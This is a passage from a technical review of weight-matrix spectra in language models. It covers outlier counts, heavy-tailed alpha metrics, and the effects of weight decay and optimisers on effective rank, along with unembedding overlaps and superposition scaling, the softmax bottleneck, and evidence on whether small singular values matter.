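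The same problem affects Dewage and colleagues' comparison of query and value matrices in Llama 3 8B, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. The value matrices had only 219 outliers per layer, compared with 1,535 for the query matrices. They take this as a sign that sharing spreads the learned structure of the value matrices over many singular values. But under their rule, a random 1,024 × 4,096 matrix would have only about 140 outliers, about a ninth of the number for a random square matrix. The difference in shape is more than enough to explain the sevenfold gap. They also found that Mistral-7B stops working without its outliers, but those outliers make up about a third of all the singular values in its attention matrices.

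The Marchenko–Pastur law can fit one weight matrix well and another in the same model poorly. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) shows two projection matrices from a trained image transformer, ViT-B/16. In one, 99.73% of the singular values were inside the fitted range, and the fitting error was 0.01. In the other, only 73% were inside, and the error was 0.74.

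Researchers often judge such fits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which converts the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions into a probability. The gap is a reasonable description of the fit, but the probability is not valid here. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) explains that the conversion assumes independent observations and a distribution fixed in advance. The eigenvalues of a matrix depend on one another, and researchers usually estimate the law's scale from the same spectrum they test. They can make a valid comparison by simulating many whole random matrices of the same shape and fitting each in the same way.

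### Heavy-tailed spectra

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argue that the model of random noise plus a few outliers is wrong for well-trained networks. In their account, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, training creates correlations at every scale, and the largest squared singular values follow a power law. If λ stands for a squared singular value (divided by the matrix's number of rows), its density in the upper tail is proportional to

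λ^(−α).

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Martin's software, WeightWatcher, determines where the tail starts and estimates α from all the values above that point.

How concentrated a spectrum is depends strongly on the exponent α. If the power law held for all 4,096 singular values of a matrix, the k-th largest squared singular value would be proportional to k^(−1/(α−1)). The stable rank would then be about 127 for α = 3 and about 9 for α = 2, compared with 1,024 for a random square matrix of the same size. In real matrices the power law covers only the tail, so the actual stable ranks can be quite different.

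According to *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), a layer with α above 6 has learned little, and a layer with α below 2 has overfitted. Values between 2 and 6 are typical of good models, and lower values in that range are better. The paper gives 2 as the ideal value for any architecture and any data. The average α over a model's layers should then predict, without test data, how well the model performs on new data. Martin and Hinrichs report that α falls between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks.

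SETOL tries to explain why. It extends the student-teacher model, a standard statistical physics model in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs, to express a layer's quality through its spectrum. The derivation adds a second condition for an ideal layer, that the eigenvalues in the tail, suitably scaled, multiply to 1. Martin and Hinrichs report that this condition and α = 2 coincide well in a small three-layer network and in large pretrained models. They call the theory semi-empirical because it combines derivations with assumptions that they justify by observation.

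The most detailed recent evidence for α comes from Prakash and Martin (2026), *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. The network fitted its training images early but did well on new ones only after about a million steps, a delay known as grokking. Later, its accuracy on new images dropped to about 50%. The average α was 4.0 before the improvement, 2.9 near the best performance and 1.1 after the collapse. Several other measures, including the size of the weights, showed no clear sign of the collapse.

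These results support using α to monitor a training run, but they don't establish 2 as a universal optimum. The average α at the best point was 2.9, and the first layer's was 3.6. In a second experiment, with a small transformer that learned modular addition, α rose during the collapse instead of falling. Prakash and Martin found that outliers that remain after shuffling a matrix's entries were a more consistent sign in both experiments. They also report that OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have an unusual number of layers with α below 2. They treat this as a warning about the models, but it could equally be evidence against the cut-off. They acknowledge that α near 2 doesn't guarantee good performance and that some very well-trained models have layers far above 2.

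Researchers also disagree about whether the tails are power laws. Nishikawa and colleagues tested the fully connected layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and rejected the power law, in line with an earlier study by Thamm and colleagues. Martin and Hinrichs reply to another critical study that a power law is easy to miss unless one fits the exponent and the start of the tail together. But their example has two starting points that fit almost equally well and give different exponents. According to *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025), the matrix's shape can also distort α, so layers with different shapes may not be comparable. The normal range of α is also unsettled. *Diffract* (2026), which applies α to language models, gives 1.5 to 3.5 as typical for neural networks, whereas Martin and Hinrichs rarely find values below 2 in the best networks.

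For superposition, the exact status of α matters less, since α depends only on the singular values, which don't determine the number of features.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. On its own, this would multiply all the singular values by the same factor and leave every effective-rank measure unchanged. The shape of the spectrum changes because gradient updates counteract the decay in some directions while the others keep shrinking.

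Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, analyse where this process ends. When training has fully converged, the shrinkage and the gradient cancel, so each weight matrix is proportional to its own gradient and nothing remains of the random initial weights. For a network without nonlinearities, they prove that every weight matrix except the last then has rank one. For a class of nonlinear networks with K layers and decay strength d, trained on a standard classification loss, the average of 1/√(stable rank) over the layers is at least

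d^(1−1/K) · e^(1−2/K).

More weight decay raises this limit and so forces the stable ranks down. (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori use "stable rank" for the square root of the quantity that usually has this name.)

The guarantee is very weak at realistic settings. With three layers and a decay strength of 0.0001, the limit is about 0.003, which every matrix with fewer than 100,000 rows already satisfies. The theorem also excludes parts of real transformers, such as the attention softmax and the rescaling between layers. The experiments are more convincing. In small networks, the stable ranks fell as weight decay increased, even when the networks made many mistakes. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also found stable ranks far below the matrix dimensions in the language models Phi-2 and GPT-J. However, by their definition, even a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of only 32.

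Weight decay can reduce rank more directly in attention, because the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. Weight decay penalises half the sum of squared weights. The smallest penalty that gives the product a singular value of c is c/2 + c/2 = c, reached when each matrix has a singular value of √c. Penalising the two matrices therefore amounts to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product. The effect of this penalty doesn't weaken as a singular value shrinks, so weak directions can disappear completely. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found this drop in rank in practice, both for the query-key product and for the product of the value and output matrices, and noted that it can harm language models.

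The effect of weight decay on rank depends on its strength. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models with the OLMo-2-1B architecture had lower-rank attention products when trained with more weight decay, but the default setting left these products nearly full rank. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) predicts that smaller batches and higher learning rates also lower the rank, provided there is some weight decay. Two models can therefore differ in effective rank because of training settings that their developers may not report.

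### The optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most language models were trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the update of each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole matrices. It replaces the recent average gradient, G = USVᵀ, with UVᵀ, which sets all nonzero singular values to 1, so directions with weak gradients change as much as those with strong ones.

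In measurements, Muon has usually led to flatter weight spectra than Adam, although a flat update doesn't have to produce a flat weight matrix. An update can rotate the singular vectors of the weights as well as change their singular values, and *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes the effect on the weight spectrum as unclear in theory.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters using ten random seeds for each optimiser. They measured the value, attention output and down matrices with several statistics, including the entropy measure with σ². Muon gave flatter spectra than Adam on every statistic from the start of training. Its results hardly varied between seeds, whereas Adam's varied a lot. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also reports higher stable ranks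 with Muon for query, key and value matrices throughout training. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that classify 3D shapes, where Muon gave higher stable and effective ranks than Adam in most layers of all three architectures.

*Muon^p* (2026) modifies Muon by raising the singular values of the update to a power p instead of setting them to 1, so strong directions keep some of their advantage. The average effective rank of the weights fell slowly with ordinary Muon and much faster with this variant. Since the two optimisers differ only in how they treat the update's singular values, this is unusually direct evidence that the optimiser shapes the weight spectrum.

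The size of the difference depends on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers three times with each optimiser. On Shakespeare's text, stable rank collapsed with AdamW but not with Muon. On CIFAR-10 images, stable rank did not collapse with AdamW, which also produced a better model than Muon.

Wang and colleagues found that Muon helps models learn rare facts. They trained models to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others in the data. Models trained with either optimiser learned the common people well, but those trained with Muon learned the rare ones much better. This doesn't establish that a model trained with Muon represents more features, because the optimiser could have caused both the flatter spectrum and the better recall without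 one leading to the other. Wang and colleagues offer a theory to connect the two, but they assume that K facts have perpendicular directions in K dimensions, which rules out superposition.

### Initial weights and training length

How much a trained matrix still resembles a random one depends partly on how much weight decay has shrunk its initial values. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, weight decay removes 0.003% of every weight at each step, which leaves about 5% of the initial value after 100,000 steps. With a decay strength of 0.01, about 74% is left. A matrix trained with the weaker decay would therefore keep far more of its initial noise, even if it had learned the same things as one trained with the stronger decay. Random variation in the gradients can also add new noise during training, so a spectrum that looks like a random matrix's doesn't prove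 that the original weights have survived.

Different parts of the spectrum also settle at different times. In block 10 of Pythia, the singular vectors with the largest singular values overlapped with the activation directions within 1,000 steps, but those with the smallest did so only much later. The value matrices of Qwen3-0.6B had a much higher stable rank in the official release than in a briefly trained model of the same shape. Anyone comparing a briefly trained model with a finished one can therefore mistake an effect of training length for an effect of data or architecture.

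### Comparing two models

If one model's query matrices have a stable rank of 40 and another's have 80, we can attribute the gap to their features only if both models were trained with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of tokens, and started from the same distribution of random weights. Each would need several random seeds, especially with Adam, because its spectra vary so much between runs. The models should also perform about equally well. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the Muon model had a prediction loss of 3.57 after 10,000 steps and the Adam model 3.92, so part of the difference in their spectra could reflect how much each had learned.

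The measurement should compare matrices of the same type at similar depths, alongside a random baseline for each matrix's shape. Shuffling each matrix's entries shows whether unusual entries alone produce the result. Any rule for counting outliers should first be tested on random matrices, where it should find almost none.

Released models from different developers rarely meet these conditions. Successive checkpoints of one training run come closer because they share their architecture, data and initial weights, but the learning rate usually changes between them and weight decay continues to act. The cleanest comparison changes only the data, for example by adding a known set of facts to one of two otherwise identical runs. Even then, a change in the spectrum shows only that the added facts altered the weights. To count the feature directions the model gained, one would still have to look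 for them directly.

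## What does the output token matrix show about packing?

Each row of the unembedding matrix belongs to a known token, so we can treat tokens as features without estimating their directions. Anyone with the weights can compute the overlap between the rows for "cat" and "dog", or between all pairs of tokens.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the output token matrix has 128,256 rows in 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 rows per dimension. If the rows are scaled to length one, the Welch bound means that some pair must overlap by at least 0.0154, and the mean squared overlap must be at least 0.000236. Random rows would have a mean squared overlap of 1/4,096, or 0.000244, which is only 3% above the minimum.

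### A toy model of width and loss

Liu, Liu and Gore proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that overlap between feature directions is one reason wider models make better predictions. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but gave each feature i its own probability p_i of being present, so some features are common and others rare. On average, one feature is active per input, and each active feature has a value between 0 and 2.

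Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features the model represents. With positive weight decay, a rare feature provides little gradient to counteract the shrinkage, so its vector tends to shrink towards zero. For negative weight decay, they replaced the shrinkage with a pull towards length one, so the model keeps representing rare features too.

With positive decay, the model is in the weak regime. It represents roughly the m most common features with little overlap, and nearly all of its loss comes from the features it leaves out. This loss is 4/3 times the sum of their probabilities, since 4/3 is the average squared value of a feature that is present. How fast the loss falls with width therefore depends on the frequencies. If p_i is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, and there are many more features than dimensions, the loss falls as

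m^(−(α−1)).

For α = 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss.

With negative weight decay, the model is in the strong regime, where it represents every feature and the loss comes from overlap between their directions. When the directions are well spread, the squared overlaps average about 1/m, where m is the model's width, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues trained models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, and fitted the loss to a power of 1/m. The exponent was 1.01 when the feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

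In m dimensions, at most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all overlap equally. In the trained models, roughly m²/2 features had small overlaps, and the rest were more crowded. When the frequencies fell very steeply (α above 1.5), the loss fell faster than 1/m, roughly as m^(−2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues observed this rule in their experiments but didn't derive it.

*Emergent phases of superposition* finds that changing the width alone can also move the toy model between partial and full representation. Below a critical width, the model drops some features and the loss depends only weakly on width. Above it, the model represents every feature and the loss falls as 1/m. In this full-representation phase, the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments it grows roughly in proportion to that number.

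### Token overlaps in open models

Liu and colleagues then examined the unembedding matrices of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token's row had length zero, so they concluded that the models are in the strong regime. After they scaled the rows to length one, the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though they considered the data too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.

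They also measured each model's prediction loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/m^a + L₀,

with the same C and a for all models but a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained to study scaling, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

The row lengths and overlaps are weak evidence that training taught the model anything about packing, because an untrained unembedding matrix also has no rows of length zero, and its random rows have a mean squared overlap of about 1/m, where m is the width. The overlap result does show that training didn't concentrate the rows in a fixed number of dimensions. When tokens far outnumber dimensions, rows of length one have a mean squared overlap of about 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio, so the PR must have grown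 roughly in proportion to the width.

Liu and colleagues support the link between overlap and loss with an argument, not a measurement. They assume that the final activation vector points exactly along the correct token's row, and expand the loss in powers of the overlaps. The main term that depends on width is proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m. The argument leaves out any error the layers make in computing the final vector.

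Width isn't the only thing that changes between these models, either. Wider models usually have more layers, so part of the fitted exponent could come from depth, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two by fitting

loss = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures the amount of training and ℓ is the number of layers. The formula agreed well with the losses of Pythia and Chinchilla models. But they fixed the exponents in advance, and the Pythia estimates of c_m, c_ℓ and L₀ came from only six models. They describe the Pythia evidence for the width and depth terms as less conclusive than that for training time, and the Chinchilla evidence as better.

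The main rival explanation is that larger models learn more of the rare features or skills in the data, as in the weak regime. This explanation would fit badly if the features were tokens. With 50,000 tokens, and the frequency of the i-th most common token proportional to 1/i, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the loss from missing features by only about 18%, not by half. But nobody knows the frequencies of the other features in a language model, so the explanation could still hold for those.

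Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection between width and loss "whose mechanism remains to be established". They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. A direct test would change the overlap between features while holding width, depth and data fixed.

### The softmax bottleneck

The width m also limits which predictions a model can make. A table of token scores, or logits, with one row per context and one column per token, is the product of a matrix with m columns (the final activation vectors) and a matrix with m rows (the transposed unembedding matrix). Its rank is therefore at most m, so all the logit vectors lie in a space of at most m dimensions, even though each has 128,256 entries in Llama 3.1 8B.

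The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Each row of log-probabilities is therefore the row of logits minus a single number, which raises the rank by at most one. If the table of true log-probabilities has rank above m + 1, the model can't reproduce it exactly. Yang and colleagues described this limit, the softmax bottleneck, in 2018.

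The bottleneck restricts only the probabilities of tokens other than the most likely one. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. One way to see this is to place the N token rows at different points on a circle. A final activation vector that points along one token's row gives that token the highest logit. At length zero, the vector gives every token a probability of 1/N, and lengthening it raises the chosen token's probability continuously towards 1. The most likely token's true probability is at least 1/N, so some length gives the right value.

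Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output does more harm during training. The gradient for the logits has one entry per vocabulary token, but the unembedding matrix reduces it to m numbers before it reaches the layers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the discarded part had about 95–99% of the gradient's length. Because the discarded and surviving parts are perpendicular, the surviving part still has about 14–31% of the length. A randomly oriented gradient would keep a similar share, √(4,096/128,256) or about 18% in Llama 3.1 8B. The compression therefore seems to come mostly from the number of dimensions, with training doing little to align the matrix with the gradient.

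To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each, a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and identical layers of width 4,096. They built each output matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, which capped its rank at a value between 32 and 4,096. Loss fell consistently as rank increased. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after about one sixteenth as much training.

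This is direct evidence that a low rank hurts, but it doesn't show why. Lower rank compresses the gradient more and also forces the token rows to overlap more. The Welch minimum for these 49,152 tokens is 0.0150 at rank 4,096 and 0.177 at rank 32, so interference between tokens could explain part of the gap.

A second experiment by Godey and Artzi gives better evidence for a training problem. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which each text repeats a single token. A transformer can in principle learn this language perfectly at any vocabulary size. A model of width 576 learned it when the vocabulary was small, but with the largest vocabulary, 131,072 tokens, the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a second path for predictions and gradients to address both the expressive limit and the gradient problem.

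### Low effective rank in small Pythia models

Some small language models get worse late in training, an effect called saturation. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) studied it in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. On one test of predicting the last word of a passage, Pythia-160M's accuracy fell from 40.3% at its best checkpoint to 38% at the end of training.

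Godey and colleagues found a matching change in the unembedding matrix. In the smaller models, the spectrum gradually flattened until it was nearly uniform, then one large singular value abruptly came to dominate it. The timing roughly matched the drop in performance. Larger models had more stable spectra. The paper measures the change as the divergence D between the normalised singular values and a uniform distribution. This is another form of effective rank, since effective rank divided by width equals e^(−D).

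They attributed saturation to the softmax bottleneck. In support, they froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices of limited rank on top of them. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also built tables of how often each token follows each sequence of four tokens. Approximating these tables at rank 1,000 to 2,000 could halve the error, but the error became negligible only at rank 10,000 to 15,000.

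These experiments show that too small a rank limits performance, but not that the collapse of the spectrum caused saturation. A collapsed matrix can still have full rank, and its weak directions can still affect the logits. The evidence that the collapse caused saturation was that the two happened at about the same time in one family of models.

### Effective rank in 108 controlled models

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested whether the link holds more generally. They trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, an open language model, on the same dataset as Pythia, systematically varying the training settings. The models had six layers, widths from 64 to 768, a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and 4 to 75 million parameters outside the token matrices. For each model, they computed the effective rank of the unembedding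 matrix from σ and divided it by the width.

Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But models with similar losses could have very different effective ranks. Among the 28M models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the width. Among the 4M models with a loss near 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%.

Controlling for all the training settings shrank the correlation to −0.26. Adding effective rank to a predictive model that already included model size, compute and number of training tokens improved its explained variance by only 0.3 percentage points. Controlling for only model size and token count gave inconsistent results, with a correlation of −0.21 using a linear fit and −0.74 using a standard scaling law.

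Effective rank followed the training settings more closely than it followed performance.

| Setting | Values | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 to 512 | rises with batch size | lowest at intermediate sizes |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | rises with weight decay | smallest models do best with weak decay, larger ones with somewhat more |
| Learning rate | 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times the recommended value | changes little | best at the recommended value |
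| Final learning rate | 0, 1% or 10% of the peak | highest at 10% | worst at 10% |
| Training tokens | 8 to 128 billion | rises with more tokens | improves with more tokens |

The last row helps explain the overall correlation. More training data improved the loss and raised the effective rank, so the two were correlated even if neither affected the other. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed when they added tokens, so they used larger batches, which also raise effective rank. They suggest that in small batches, common tokens dominate the gradient and push many rows in similar directions.

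The effect of weight decay here is the opposite of its usual effect in attention, where more decay lowers the rank of the query-key product. It also complicates the comparison with Liu and colleagues' toy model, where weaker decay increases overlap because the model gives more features a direction. In the OLMo-style models, weaker decay also increased the average cosine similarity between rows, but the vocabulary was the same at every setting. The extra overlap probably came from rows concentrating in fewer dimensions, so weight decay in a real model isn't a simple control for how many features it represents.

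If a larger batch improved the loss by raising effective rank, controlling for the settings would hide that effect. The direct comparisons are more convincing. For example, ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate gave a higher effective rank but a worse loss.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested saturation by training a 14M model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that it ran attention and the feed-forward step one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply, but neither happened in the new model. When they trained it on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, its effective rank became much lower, but the loss still didn't rise. Low effective rank therefore isn't enough to cause saturation. The decline in this run was gradual, though, so an abrupt collapse like Pythia's could still be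 harmful.

Effective rank was somewhat more useful for predicting damage from quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. Some 4M models trained with weak weight decay performed well despite a very low effective rank, but got much worse after quantisation. Effective rank didn't reliably predict how well models learned from fine-tuning or how much they forgot.

Godey and colleagues found that the bottleneck hurt performance in models with fewer than 1,000 dimensions. All 108 models were narrower than this, so excess width doesn't explain the lack of a reliable link. It is unknown whether the findings hold for large models. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing effective ranks only between models trained with matching settings, and always alongside direct tests of performance.

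### Features that are not tokens

Token rows can help interpret other features in the final layer. The inner product of a feature direction with a token's row measures how much the feature raises or lowers that token's logit. For example, a direction for "this text is French" should raise the logits of French words. This method works less well for features that only intermediate layers use, because those features may have no meaningful effect on the next token.

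We can't tell from the overlap between tokens whether these other features overlap. Suppose a model has 4,096 perpendicular features, and each token's row is the sum of all 4,096 feature directions with random plus and minus signs. Once scaled to unit length, the rows have a mean squared overlap of about 1/4,096. This fits the pattern Liu and colleagues found, even though the features don't overlap.

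High overlap between tokens may reflect similar usage rather than a shortage of dimensions, so it isn't always harmful. For example, both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", and Liu and colleagues note that such shared contexts tend to pull token rows together.

Predicting a token is also a different task from reading features inside the network, because only one token comes next. The output only has to rank that token above the others, which is possible even in two dimensions. Inside the network, many features can be active at once, and later layers may need the value of each. Reliably picking one token out of 128,256 therefore doesn't show that a model could read 25 active features out of a million.

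## Are directions with small singular values unimportant?

Every effective-rank measure gives small singular values less weight than large ones, so using one to count the dimensions a network relies on assumes that directions with small singular values matter little. *Neural Rank Collapse* (Zangrando, Deidda et al., 2024) offers some support for this, summarising earlier evidence that removing relatively small singular values can make a model much smaller while maintaining or even improving its performance. But a singular value only measures how strongly a matrix stretches a direction. It doesn't measure how much the network sends through that direction, which may be very little when the singular value is large or a great deal when it is small.

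### The closest matrix and the closest function

The usual justification for discarding small singular values is the Eckart–Young theorem. It states that keeping the k largest singular values of W and setting the rest to zero gives the closest matrix to W of rank k or less. The error here is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, which equals the sum of the discarded σ_i².

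A network depends on the matrix's outputs, though, and the theorem doesn't take the inputs into account. Setting σ_i to zero changes the output for an input x by

−σ_i ⟨v_i, x⟩ u_i,

where v_i and u_i are the input and output singular vectors. Because the output vectors are perpendicular, the average squared error from removing several directions is the sum over those directions of

σ_i² · E[⟨v_i, x⟩²],

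where E denotes the average over inputs. This matches the Eckart–Young error only if the inputs are equally strong in every direction.

The effect on the model's predictions also depends on how later layers use the output. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, removing direction i changes the loss by approximately −σ_i ⟨v_i, x⟩ ⟨u_i, g⟩, as long as the change is small.

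In the following example, a matrix has two directions, and the one with the smaller singular value carries more signal.

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 2 | 0.5 |
| Typical size of the input | 1 | 16 |
| Typical size of the output | 2 | 8 |
| Factor applied by a later layer | 10 | 1 |
| Typical size after that layer | 20 | 8 |

The best rank-one approximation keeps only the first direction. It loses 6% of the matrix's energy (0.25 of 4.25) but 94% of the average squared output (64 of 68). However, if the later layer amplifies the first output tenfold, the first direction becomes the more important one.

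The participation ratio is 1.12 for the singular values 2 and 0.5, and also 1.12 for the output sizes 2 and 8. Both results correctly indicate one dominant direction, but they don't show that the dominant direction in the weights differs from the one in the outputs.

### Weighting the decomposition by activations

Compression researchers ran into this problem because they want to replace a large matrix with a smaller one without degrading the model's performance. *AA-SVD* (2026) describes activation-aware methods, which fit the smaller matrix to the inputs the layer receives.

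*Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) explains the basic method, which it credits to Yuan and colleagues. Let the columns of X be activation vectors collected from sample text. Instead of looking for the matrix W_k of rank k that is closest to W, the method tries to minimise the output error

‖W_k X − WX‖.

To do this, it multiplies W by a scaling matrix S calculated from the inputs X, keeps the k largest singular values of WS, and multiplies the result by S⁻¹. If SSᵀ = XXᵀ, then ‖AX‖ = ‖AS‖ for any matrix A, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. In that case, the Eckart–Young theorem implies that the result has the smallest output error possible at rank k. In the two-direction example, S has 1 and 16 on its diagonal, so WS has singular values 2 and 8, and the method keeps the second direction, which the ordinary approximation discards.

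*Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)*, by Harder, Becking and colleagues (2026), also takes later layers into account. It starts from the activation-aware solution and uses a signal passed backwards through the model to weight each entry by its influence. A scaling matrix generally can't represent a separate weight for every entry, so a single decomposition no longer gives the solution. AIR instead adjusts the two factors of the low-rank matrix in turn by least squares, in one sweep that can't increase the weighted error.

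They compared models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better. When the compressed models kept 60% of their parameters or fewer, AIR improved perplexity by more than 18% over SVD-LLM(W), a method that uses only the activations. Storing an n × n matrix of rank r as two factors takes 2nr numbers, so keeping 60% of the parameters leaves a rank of only 0.3n. This is fairly heavy compression, so it matters a lot which directions the method keeps.

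*SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) learns the scaling instead of calculating it. It gives every row and column of a matrix its own factor and adjusts these factors to reduce the output error of the compressed matrix. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it was competitive with closely related methods. The learned scaling also lowered the entropy used to calculate the effective rank, and this reduction correlated strongly with the compression loss.

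This result makes the effective rank of a raw weight matrix harder to interpret. Row and column scaling is reversible, so the scaled matrix contains the same information as the original, yet its effective rank is lower. Part of the original matrix's effective rank therefore reflected the scale of individual coordinates.

### Removing one tenth at a time

In *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2024), later retitled *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow removed singular values to find out which parts of the spectrum a model needs. For Pythia, they ranked the singular values of each matrix and split them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

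Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did considerable damage for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the smaller singular values also contributed, but progressively less as they got smaller. The model was less sensitive to changes in the attention output matrices, where only a few singular values had much effect.

In the up and down matrices, by contrast, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. This shows that the model needs the activation directions that overlap with these matrices' small outliers, which the overlap alone did not show.

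The shape of these matrices explains part of the result. Pythia-410M has a width of 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer. The smallest tenth of the singular values holds about 3% of the energy in a random 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, but less than 0.1% in a random square matrix. Removing the smallest tenth is therefore a much larger change to an up or down matrix than to a query matrix. But a tenth from the middle of the random 4,096 × 1,024 spectrum has two to three times as much energy as the smallest tenth. If energy determined importance, removing the smallest tenth should still have done the least damage.

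Staats and colleagues suggest that training affects square matrices differently from those that are far from square. In a square matrix, many singular values start near zero, and training makes some directions much stronger while leaving most of the rest negligible. In a matrix that is far from square, no singular values start near zero, so training can also adjust a direction by weakening it. For example, suppose every singular value starts at 1, and the activations have a typical size of 16 along one direction and 1 along the others. If training halves only the singular value for the first direction, that value becomes the smallest in the matrix, but the direction still produces an output of 8, compared with 1 for each of the others.

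In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, Staats and colleagues add a linear random-matrix model to explain how directions with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones. They also report that removing the singular values outside the random range raised perplexity far more than removing values from inside it.

If removing a direction damages a network, the network depends on that direction, but the direction needn't contain anything learned. Staats and colleagues showed this in another experiment, in which they trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The ordinary network classified 53.5% of the test images correctly and the frozen one 46%. When the researchers removed singular values making up 80% of the total from the first two layers of each, accuracy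 fell to 50% in the ordinary network and to chance in the frozen one. The frozen network's later layers had learned to use the details of a random transformation, and the removal eliminated those details.

Their other lazily trained network, whose weights had stayed close to their initial values, gave a similar result. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values lowered its accuracy significantly but had a negligible effect on an ordinary network. A part of the spectrum that looks random is therefore not always safe to remove.

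### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task, changes the importance of small singular values. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. In one version of the experiment, they removed a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings before fine-tuning, and in the other they removed them afterwards.

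Removing the largest tenth of the singular values lowered accuracy significantly, whether Staats and colleagues did so before or after fine-tuning. When they removed the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five random seeds, but when they removed it afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they report that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten.

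They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning updates are usually small compared with the original weights. If an update strengthens a direction that the original matrix hardly used, that direction can still have a fairly small singular value in the updated matrix, even though the new task depends on it.

The experiment doesn't establish this, however, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing singular values only if they are removed beforehand. The small singular values could have been just as important before fine-tuning as after it. The results for Pythia support this possibility, since its up and down matrices depended on their smallest singular values without any task fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would train both models for the same number of steps after the removal, or train neither.

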